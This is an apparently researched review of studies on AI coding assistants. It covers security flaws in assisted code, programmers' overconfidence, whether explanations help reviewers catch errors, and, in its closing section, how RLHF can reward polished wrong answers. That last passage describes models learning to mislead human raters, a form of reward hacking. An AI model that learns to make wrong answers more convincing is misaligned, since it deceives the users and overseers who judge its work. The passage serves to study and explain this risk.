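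C leaves the handling of memory to the programmer, which makes dangerous mistakes easy. One function had to write an item's details into a space of limited size. A student accepted a suggestion that worked roughly like this:

```c
sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea", quantity, item_name, price);
```

This line doesn't limit how much text it writes, so if a user enters a very long item name, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The similar function `snprintf` takes a maximum length and would have prevented this. The student's version passed the basic tests.

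Three of the researchers read every program for such bugs without knowing who had used the assistant. They then compared the number of severe bugs per line of code. An ordinary significance test wouldn't have been much help, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are alike. Sandoval and colleagues instead borrowed a method from medical trials, which tests whether a treatment is worse by more than a chosen margin. They chose 10 percent and tested this hypothesis:

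average bug rate with the assistant > 1.10 × average bug rate without it

If the data would be very unlikely under the hypothesis that the assistant raises the bug rate by at least 10 percent, the increase is probably smaller, if there is one at all. For functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a runnable program, the p-value was 0.04, which supports that conclusion. For functions that also passed the tests, it was 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

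The 10 percent is therefore a tolerance the researchers chose, not an increase they observed. On average, the assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line, and 22 percent fewer in functions that passed the tests. Later papers have sometimes misread the 10 percent figure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as finding that AI suggestions cause "only 10% more security bugs".

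The result also depends on counting bugs per line. Assisted students wrote longer programs (281 lines on average versus 248), and extra lines lower the rate even if the number of bugs stays the same. The order reverses when bugs are counted per function, where the paper's totals come to 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function with the assistant and 2.09 without it. Neither measure suggests a large effect.

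Sandoval and colleagues also traced the origin of 564 bugs in the assisted students' programs. The students had written 60 percent of the code and 63 percent of the bugs, so the assistant's code was about as buggy as theirs. The assistant could still spread a particular mistake. Of the assisted students' programs, 24 relied on memory that might already have been released, and in 17 of those the mistake had first appeared in one of the assistant's suggestions.

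### An easier problem and a harder one

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that was then also based on Codex. Their 25 participants, mostly graduate students, each solved one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. They had an hour for each problem and knew that their code should be secure. The problems were to write a sign-in function and to carry out a series of transactions listed in a file.

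The researchers checked working solutions to the sign-in problem for 11 kinds of vulnerability and working solutions to the transaction problem for 12. Scores ranged from 0 for a solution with every kind to 100 for a solution with none.

| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, median score | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Sign-in, average score | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Transactions, median score | 54.2 | 41.7 |
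| Transactions, average score | 56.7 | 50.0 |

Participants found the transaction problem harder, and the abstract reports that Copilot use was associated with more secure solutions on harder problems. The evidence for this is weak, because the p-value was 0.36 and a gap that large would often arise by chance. Each vulnerability on the transaction problem was worth 8.3 points, so the average scores differed by less than one vulnerability per program. Among the 17 people with working solutions to both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without it. The researchers decided to classify the problems as easier and harder only after they saw participants struggling with the second one.

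They suggest that people facing a hard problem look for any solution that works and stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay about as secure as before. The recordings partly fit this, since participants edited 17 percent of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem and 22 percent on the easier one. On the harder problem, people without Copilot were also less confident that their code was secure, and their scores were somewhat lower, so their doubts may have been justified.

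### Free Gemini, paid Gemini or no AI

Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers from 42 countries, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and the rest used no AI. All the developers wrote part of a Python website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers instructed them to pay attention to security and gave them two days to send in their work, though most needed only a few hours.

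Of the 159 programs, 138 worked. Each of these got one point for each of five common flaws that it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, so the typical program had about three of the five flaws:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Allows SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
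| Lets text from one user run as code in another's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Doesn't check input properly | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Lets another website act in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The differences between the three groups' scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Jost and colleagues correctly conclude that Gemini did not make the code significantly more secure, but this result does not show that Gemini made no difference.

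The researchers planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which, given how much individual scores varied, means a gap of roughly 0.6 points between the best and worst groups. They scored only the 138 working programs, which lowered that chance to about 74 percent. The gap they found between paid Gemini and no AI was 0.45 points. If the true gap is that size, an experiment like this would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time.

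After adjusting for experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that paid Gemini multiplied the odds of avoiding a given flaw by 1.54, with a plausible range from 1.06 to 2.25. This comparison was significant on its own (p = 0.025), but p rose to 0.065 after a correction for comparing three pairs of groups. For free Gemini, the estimate was 1.31, with a range from 0.88 to 1.93. These ranges are consistent with a sizable benefit and make it unlikely that Gemini made code much less secure.

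Most of the apparent benefit came from password storage and SQL injection. Of the programs written without AI, 19 of 47 stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of 91 written with it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time, but this was the largest of five differences, so chance is a somewhat more plausible explanation than that figure implies. One participant had used the wrong placeholder in an SQL query, and Gemini corrected it to a question mark. Another reported that Gemini's first version of the login code stored passwords as plain text.

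Programming experience did have a statistically significant effect. According to the paper's main table, about five extra years of experience multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.23 (the text also gives 1.43). Jost and colleagues infer that Gemini can't replace experience, but a significant result for experience and a non-significant one for Gemini don't show that experience matters more. The estimate for paid Gemini, 1.54, is larger but less certain than the one for five extra years of programming.

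Previous security experience didn't help. Among people who didn't use AI, those with and without it scored almost the same. Among users of paid Gemini, people without security experience averaged 2.68 and people with it averaged 2.00. Perhaps the less experienced accepted good suggestions that others rejected, but these subgroups had only 19 and 31 people.

The experiment also has weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The main text doesn't state whether participants were randomly assigned to groups. Afterwards, the researchers excluded 30 people who had broken the rules on AI use, including 14 from the free Gemini group and seven from the group without AI. The remaining participants may therefore have differed between groups.

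All three groups rated the security of their own programs highly, at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini on a seven-point scale, even though the programs had three of five common flaws. Gemini users were only slightly more confident than the others. Some trusted it for poor reasons, and one wrote that since it was the paid version, "it must generate good code, right?"

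### Working code with the same holes

The clearest benefit of an assistant in any of these experiments was getting programs to work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks. Each developer had Copilot, by then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for one task chosen at random but not for the other. The researchers recorded the screens to check that the developers followed the rules, and told them the code would be judged on security as well as function.

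The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to show the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system that lets a program into an account without learning the password. For each task, 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not:

| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: working solutions | 22 | 22 |
| Connection: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
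| Connection: "I solved this task securely" | 14 agreed | 17 agreed |
| OAuth: working solutions | 20 | 10 |
| OAuth: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| OAuth: "I solved this task securely" | 17 agreed | 14 agreed |
| Fully secure solutions to either task | 0 | 0 |

On the OAuth task, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45 to 91 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.007). But nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot.

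On the connection task, a secure program has to check that the server's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, is genuine and that it belongs to the server the program meant to reach. Without the second check, an attacker can present a genuine certificate for a different website and read everything the program sends. All 44 developers left out the second check. Also, 19 of the 22 without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version, which may leave an insecure one in use. Programs with these flaws still connect, so running them doesn't reveal the problem.

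None of the OAuth solutions included the random value that lets a program confirm that a reply belongs to its own request. Two people, both working without Copilot, also sent data unencrypted.

When everyone in both groups makes the same mistake, an experiment can't show whether an assistant makes that mistake more or less common. These results are therefore weak evidence that Copilot has no effect on security in general. They do show that code can work much better and still have the same serious flaws.

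Time pressure doesn't explain the flaws, since participants had two hours for both tasks and those who had Copilot for the OAuth task took about 50 minutes on average. Many seem to have stopped once the program worked.

The ratings in the table differ from the Stanford pattern. Over both tasks, 31 of 44 developers believed their solution was secure when they had Copilot, and 31 of 44 believed so without it. Three with Copilot and eight without it said their solution was not secure, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these judgments. Some of the unassisted developers also misjudged whether their program worked. On the OAuth task, 14 of them thought they had solved the problem securely, but only 10 had a fully working program.

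### Few programmers ask for security

Although the developers knew that security mattered, only seven of the 44 mentioned it to Copilot. Five of those had copied the wording from the task description, and the other two raised it deliberately. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer accepted any certificate, with a note that this should change before real use, and Copilot fixed the problem when the developer asked it to double-check. The other developer asked for a security review of working OAuth code, received relevant advice about storing login data, and finished the task without using it.

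Mousavi and colleagues then tested what would have happened if more people had asked about security. They reopened 38 of the saved conversations and added one request, to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected the outdated or missing protocol version in 13 of 14 programs. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42 percent of cases, and in nearly half of the rest it only recommended the check. On the OAuth task it suggested storing secrets more safely, but it didn't mention the random value or two other protections that were missing.

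A single sentence could have removed some of the flaws, at least on the easier task. But the researchers added it themselves, so the developers never had to think of it or decide whether to accept the changes. Someone who trusted the review could also have become more confident in an OAuth program that still had most of its flaws.

The 15 professional engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* were no more likely to ask. In interviews, they first talked about how they deal with security and AI. Then 14 of them did a programming task of their choice with Gemini CLI, an agent that can edit files and run commands by itself. None mentioned security in their opening request, although they had just been discussing it. (One passage of the paper puts this at 12 of the 14.)

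Only two of the 14 found a security problem that wasn't mentioned in the task. One had asked the agent for a function that lets users update their profiles. She noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different user number. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained after it had finished. The agent replied that attackers might be able to overload the program, a risk he hadn't considered.

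The researchers argue that AI leads programmers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. Their observations fit this, but they had no comparison group working without AI. The Android experiment by Acar and colleagues showed that programmers also neglected security before these tools existed. In addition, the engineers' instructions didn't mention security, and some engineers said they would be stricter at work.

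Programmers' behavior may also differ from what they say about their own caution. Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals in 2023 and 2024. Most distrusted AI suggestions, and they said they checked them much as they would a colleague's code, yet they widely used AI for security-critical work. Several of the 15 engineers likewise compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work needs checking, but this didn't reliably lead them to ask about security.

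The wording of the request may matter more as agents write whole programs. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had a coding agent build six web applications twice, once from an ordinary description and once with a list of security requirements added. He confirmed 51 security problems in the ordinary versions and 24 in the versions with requirements, none of which were in the two most serious categories. The agent built each version only once, so some of the difference could be random, but the version with requirements had fewer problems in all six pairs.

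Even detailed requirements didn't remove every problem, and many people won't write any. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined public applications built with the agents Claude Code or Lovable, and found that vulnerabilities were similarly common with either agent. The study had no comparable programs written by hand, so it can't show whether the agents made security worse. Neither study observed people deciding whether to trust the result.

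### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | AI tool | Task | Security with AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex in a separate window | Five short tasks in three languages, 2 hours | Worse on most tasks | Higher |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex in the editor | One C program, 2 weeks | Similar rate of severe bugs | Not reported |
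| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot | Two C problems, 1 hour each | No significant difference | Higher on the harder problem |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Free or paid Gemini | Part of a Python website, 2 days | No significant difference, but higher average scores | Slightly higher |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Two Java tasks, 2 hours | No fully secure solutions in either condition | No significant difference |
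| *From Preventive to Reactive* | 15 engineers, 14 of whom wrote code | Gemini CLI | One task of their choice | No comparison group | No comparison group |

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the Stanford experiment's overall result fell just short of significance. The same modest harm could appear in one small experiment and not reach significance in another.

Asare and colleagues think the three early experiments conflict mainly because each tested a different tool. But all three tools were based on Codex, and the way people used them differed more. The Stanford participants could request a whole function in a separate window and paste it in, whereas the students in the shopping-list experiment got short suggestions and still wrote most of the code themselves. A programmer who adds two lines at a time has more chances to notice a mistake, although many of these students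 accepted unsafe lines anyway.

Differences between the tasks are a more convincing explanation. In the Stanford experiment, security depended largely on a single choice, such as which cipher or signing library to use, so a bad suggestion from the assistant made the whole solution insecure. The C programs had many places for small memory errors, and students made these about as often as Codex did. On the connection task, developers overlooked the server's name with or without help, so Copilot could hardly make their code less secure.

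The age of the tool probably matters too. SQL injection was more common among people with the assistant in the Stanford experiment, but less common in the Gemini experiment, at 7 and 14 percent with AI and 21 percent without. Newer models may use placeholders more often. But the Stanford participants wrote their SQL code in JavaScript and the Gemini participants wrote theirs in Python, which could also explain the difference.

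Differences in experience only partly explain the results. Experience helped in the Gemini experiment, but the professionals in the Copilot experiment produced no secure solutions. Of the 15 engineers, two found an unstated problem, and one of them had only about two years' experience.

The researchers also measured security in different ways. The Stanford percentages included broken and unfinished programs, while Jost and colleagues scored only working ones. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line, and Mousavi and colleagues asked whether a solution had any flaw at all. That last measure would miss an improvement from five flaws to one. Egli and Balebako attribute much of the conflict in this field to such inconsistent methods. The disagreement extends beyond experiments with people. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed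 24 studies and found reports of both better and worse code, with the request, the task and the developer's expertise among the main influences.

None of the four other experiments reused the Stanford tasks. If researchers gave those tasks to a larger group, with some people using Codex, some using a current assistant and some using no AI, they could find out whether the original result was partly due to chance and whether newer tools produce a different one.

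## Whether explanations help programmers notice mistakes

Some participants in the Purdue study said they had believed ChatGPT's wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explanations in an experiment with 86 Python programmers. The programmers missed about half of the errors, and explanations did not help them overall.

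### A check that looks right

An assertion is a line in a program that checks a condition and stops the program with an error message if the condition is false. The assertions in this experiment checked the value a function returned. Some researchers hope programmers can review a few assertions instead of reading all the code an AI has written, but that works only if programmers can tell when an assertion is wrong.

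Kaufman and colleagues took 26 small functions from HumanEval, a set of problems OpenAI published for testing code-writing models. For each function they chose one correct and one incorrect assertion that GPT models had written for earlier research. An assertion counted as correct if it never stopped the program when the function returned a right result, even if it let some wrong results through.

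About two-thirds of the participants were professional developers. Each participant received ten assertions. For each one, they read the function, which they could assume was correct, and a description of what it did. They then judged whether the assertion was correct and how completely it described the function, and rated how confident they were.

One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. For `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]` it returns `[2, 3]`. This is the incorrect assertion, with clearer variable names:

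```python
assert result == sorted([
    x for x in first
    if x in second
    and result.count(x) == 1
])
```

The first line requires the function's result to equal a sorted list, which the next three lines build. The second line goes through the elements of the first input list. The third keeps an element only if it is also in the second input list. The fourth keeps it only if it appears exactly once in the function's result.

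The fourth line doesn't rule out repeats, though it seems to, because it counts how often each number appears in the function's result. Suppose the lists are `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, so the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps both 1s, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result. It then compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and wrongly stops the program.

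The function's description includes two examples, but the first list has no repeats in either, so a programmer who tried the assertion on both would see it pass despite the mistake.

The correct assertion for the same function was:

```python
assert (
    all(x in first and x in second for x in result)
    and result == sorted(set(result))
)
```

The second line of the correct assertion requires every element of the result to be in both lists. The third requires the result to stay the same after Python removes repeats and sorts it. The assertion never rejects a correct result, but it is incomplete because a function that always returned an empty list would pass. Of the participants who saw it, 92 percent recognised it as correct, while only 10 percent of those who saw the incorrect assertion recognised it as incorrect. This was the largest gap for any of the functions.

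### Half of the wrong assertions got through

Across all the functions, participants judged 73.9 percent of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when participants judged wrongly.

The participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, but leaned towards accepting both. They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones, whereas someone guessing would accept both equally often. The 49 percent figure therefore doesn't show that they were guessing, even though it is close to what guessing between two options would produce.

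Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept an AI's suggestions, or that finding an error may take more mental work than confirming that an assertion is correct. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI's involvement mattered. The response times fit the second explanation. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong judgments took about the same time. This doesn't prove that the participants who accepted an incorrect assertion would have found the error if they had looked for longer.

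The researchers had planned to study comments and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it didn't appear for every function. For one that deals with matching parentheses, 82 percent caught the incorrect assertion and only 18 percent recognised the correct one. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who judged well.

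### Comments that didn't help

Some participants saw an assertion by itself, while others saw it with one of four kinds of comment. For the correct assertion above, the comments were roughly these:

| Kind of comment | What it told the reader |
|---|---|
| Exact | Every element of the result is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no repeats |
| Under-specified | The same, but without mentioning repeats |
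| Over-specified | The same as the exact comment, plus a false claim that each element appears only once in both lists |
| Incorrect | The result contains every element that the lists share (the assertion doesn't check this), with nothing about sorting or repeats |

The researchers found no significant improvement from comments, even exact ones, though they had predicted that comments would help. Participants took about 20 seconds longer when they had a comment.

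Under-specified comments lowered the odds of a correct judgment to 0.58 times the odds with exact comments. For someone who would be right 65 percent of the time with an exact comment, that would mean a drop to about 52 percent. Yet participants were more confident with an under-specified comment (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99).

In the abstract, the researchers attribute both effects to "low-quality explanations", but they report them only for under-specified comments, not for over-specified or incorrect ones. The drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because its p-value was 0.037, and a simple correction for comparing three kinds of flawed comment with the exact one would raise that to about 0.11. The rise in confidence had a p-value of 0.005 and would still be significant after the same correction.

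The experiment doesn't test whether polished writing hides errors, because these comments differed in what they stated, not in how well they were written. It is evidence, though, against the idea that an accurate explanation will help readers notice a mistake. An exact comment on a wrong assertion describes the mistake in English but doesn't identify it as a mistake. An under-specified comment may do harm because it describes a simpler check than the code performs, so a reader who relies on it may never look closely at the condition it leaves out.

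Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem and then showed them a GPT-4 solution with or without comments. The comments affected how much of the solution the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. But all the solutions were correct, so the study did not test whether comments help programmers notice mistakes.

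### How the errors slip by

To find out how people reached their judgments, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. Everyone saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments.

In 31 of the 50 judgments, the programmer first read the English description or comment and then checked whether the code matched it. Many checked one requirement at a time. This works well when the assertion leaves something out. One incorrect assertion didn't check that the inputs were whole numbers, and a participant who compared it with the description noticed the omission. In the main experiment, 75 percent of participants had caught an incorrect assertion for that function.

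The method works less well when each requirement seems to have matching code. In the example with the two lists, a reader who looks for "sorted", "in both lists" and "no repeats" will find a likely piece of code for each. The reader can see the mistake only by working out what `count` is counting.

Trying an input with a repeated element would also have revealed the mistake. In 18 of the 29 cases where programmers judged an assertion incorrect, they used an example that made it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. They only occasionally tried to make an assertion fail when it looked right. In 12 judgments, programmers relied on a feeling that the assertion was correct or incorrect, and these included seven of the 11 wrong judgments in these sessions.

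The ten programmers were right 78 percent of the time, a higher rate than in the main experiment. Having to explain themselves may have made them more careful. But the researchers had picked the five functions mostly for their extreme results, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Complicated code may make errors harder to notice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A label stating that a human or an AI had written it made no detectable difference. In the assertion experiment, the incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones on one measure, but this didn't explain why participants missed them.

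### How many errors remain after review

The accuracy figures can be turned into an estimate of how much a review achieves. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 assertions, 10 percent of them are wrong, and the reviewers are as accurate as the participants in this experiment:

- They accept 73.9 percent of the 900 correct assertions, or about 665.
- They accept 51 percent of the 100 wrong assertions, or 51.

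The share of wrong assertions among those they accept is therefore

51 ÷ (665 + 51) ≈ 0.07

About 7 percent of the accepted assertions are wrong, compared with 10 percent before the review. The reviewers remove 49 wrong assertions, but they also throw out about 235 correct ones.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common wrong assertions are before anyone checks them:

| Wrong before review | Wrong among those accepted |
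|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 40.8% |

If the AI made half as many mistakes, with 5 percent of its assertions wrong, 3.5 percent of the assertions that reviewers accepted would be wrong. The figure would be nearly as low, at 3.8 percent, if the AI stayed the same but reviewers caught 74 percent of its mistakes instead of 49 percent.

In practice the share could be higher or lower. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who rarely see a mistake may look less carefully. But an assertion that is wrong in this sense will sometimes stop a working program, and somebody will then notice. Many of the security flaws in the earlier experiments would never be noticed this way.

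### Longer explanations in code review

In code review, a programmer decides whether a project should accept a proposed change to its code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people with programming experience made this decision for nine real changes to a collection of Python programs. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with a list of reasons too, and three with the reasons and further explanations that appeared when they pointed at highlighted code. The reasons averaged 320 words per change, and the further explanations added 473.

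| What participants saw | Average trust (1 to 5) | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| With reasons and further explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the AI most when they had the fullest explanations, but followed it most often when they had only the reasons. After correction for multiple comparisons, trust was significantly higher with the fullest explanations than with none, and participants followed the recommendation significantly more often with reasons than without. The drop from 89 to 77 percent was not significant.

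Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. One participant noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation, and decided against the recommendation. Such objections might be useful when the AI is wrong, but every recommendation in the experiment matched what the project had decided, so by that standard the extra disagreement made participants less accurate.

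For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice. It also can't separate the effect of style from that of content, since the longer explanations contained more information. A programming error made some changes appear more often with certain kinds of explanation, so differences between the changes may also have affected the results.

### Business users and a neater layout

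Someone who can't read code has to judge it by the explanation alone. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales data. For each analysis, a language model had written and run the code and described the method and results in English. The researchers corrected any descriptions that didn't match the code. Every analysis had at least one flaw.

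A highlighted note with each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and the three who did best received a bonus. They still missed many serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to notice. In one task, five of the ten participants noticed that the AI tried only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. In another, nobody objected when the AI looked for the best sales strategy only within the range of what the company had done before, which ruled out spending more on advertising than in the past.

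In a second survey with 18 people, the researchers split the descriptions into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task in this form caught the flaw. When the researchers also listed two alternative methods for each step, only four of nine caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. On some other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found more flaws.

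The result for the pricing task is evidence against the idea that a tidy presentation hides mistakes, but it comes from a handful of people. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout was not the only change, and the study had no group without explanations. The study shows that a warning and an accurate description are not enough for these users to catch errors reliably, but it provides little evidence about whether good writing made them miss any.

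### Persuasive wording and length

None of these experiments gave programmers both a polished and a plain version of the same wrong answer. The closest tests of writing style come from outside programming.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a few facts about the person. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty.

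Explanations did not significantly change how often participants were right. Participants who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. More persuasive wording didn't make participants follow the AI even more often, and they followed extremely persuasive explanations somewhat less often than neutral ones.

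This suggests that having an explanation mattered more than how forceful it was. But the most persuasive version used exaggerated and manipulative language, unlike the calm, textbook-like tone that the Purdue participants described. Participants in this study also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which programmers reading an answer usually don't.

The length of an explanation and the certainty it expresses had clearer effects in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In one experiment, 179 people estimated how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. The researchers varied the certainty the model expressed ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none).

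People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the increase in confidence was not purely an effect of style. Most participants knew little about the subjects, whereas a programmer can often check the reasoning or run the code.

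Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence, which could be useful if the doubt appeared in answers that were likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording matched the probability the model had computed for its answer. In those cases, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with the model's usual explanations. In the Purdue language analysis, ChatGPT's answers used fewer tentative words than the human ones, so they may have given readers less warning of possible mistakes.

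### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources would work better than explanations. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a chatbot's answer that was correct half the time. This is how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot:

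| Chatbot's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Incorrect | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with incorrect ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. (Agreement with incorrect answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

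People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, the chatbot answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may partly explain the result.

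Contradictions in programming answers can be harder to spot. In the C++ example from the Purdue audit, a reader had to understand the code to see that ChatGPT's closing remark contradicted its correction.

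## How training on human ratings can reward convincing wrong answers

Developers use people's judgments of answers to train chatbots, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. If raters miss errors and like polished writing, RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which raters approved 30 percent of a model's wrong programs before RLHF and 48 percent after it, although critics have found problems with the setup.

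### From ratings to a chatbot

RLHF has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
3. The chatbot writes answers to new requests and the reward model scores them. A training program then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

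The reward model stands in for the raters because paying people to judge every answer in the third step would cost too much. Developers usually base it on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting the results of comparisons, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026):

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B to the same request. It equals the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards, r(A) − r(B). The sigmoid function turns any number *x* into a probability between 0 and 1, using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. If both answers have the same reward, the probability is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95 percent.

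Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is correct, so correct answers get higher rewards only to the extent that raters choose them. The same is true of long or confident answers.

### When the wrong answer wins

Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A rater notices the error with probability *d* and then picks the correct answer. A rater who misses the error picks the polished answer with probability *s*. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

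(1 − d) × s

If raters prefer the wrong answer more than half the time, it gets the higher reward and training favours it. With *s* = 0.8, this happens when 1 − *d* is greater than 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so when *d*, the share of errors raters notice, is below 0.375. If raters notice 20 percent of errors, they prefer the wrong answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.58 higher than the correct one.

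The threshold depends on how much raters like polish:

| Raters who miss the error and pick the polished answer (*s*) | Training favours the wrong answer if raters notice fewer than |
|---|---|
| 50% | never |
| 60% | 17% of errors |
| 80% | 37.5% of errors |
| 90% | 44% of errors |
| 100% | 50% of errors |

The Purdue participants overlooked errors 39 percent of the time. At that rate, the correct answer would win most comparisons even if everyone who missed the error picked the polished answer. But some errors may be much harder to notice than others. Suppose raters always notice six errors out of ten and never notice the other four. Their average is about the same as in the Purdue study, but with *s* = 0.8 the wrong answer wins 80 percent of the comparisons involving those four errors.

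The example also assumes that the correct answer is less polished. If both answers are equally polished, a rater who misses the error has no reason to favour either, so the wrong answer wins at most half the time. A chatbot that can write a correct and polished answer therefore gets the highest reward by doing so. The danger is greatest for questions it can't answer correctly, where better writing is the main way to get a higher reward.

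Votes on question-and-answer sites can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a language model with a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The model's answers became longer and worse.

### Ten raters judge programs before and after training

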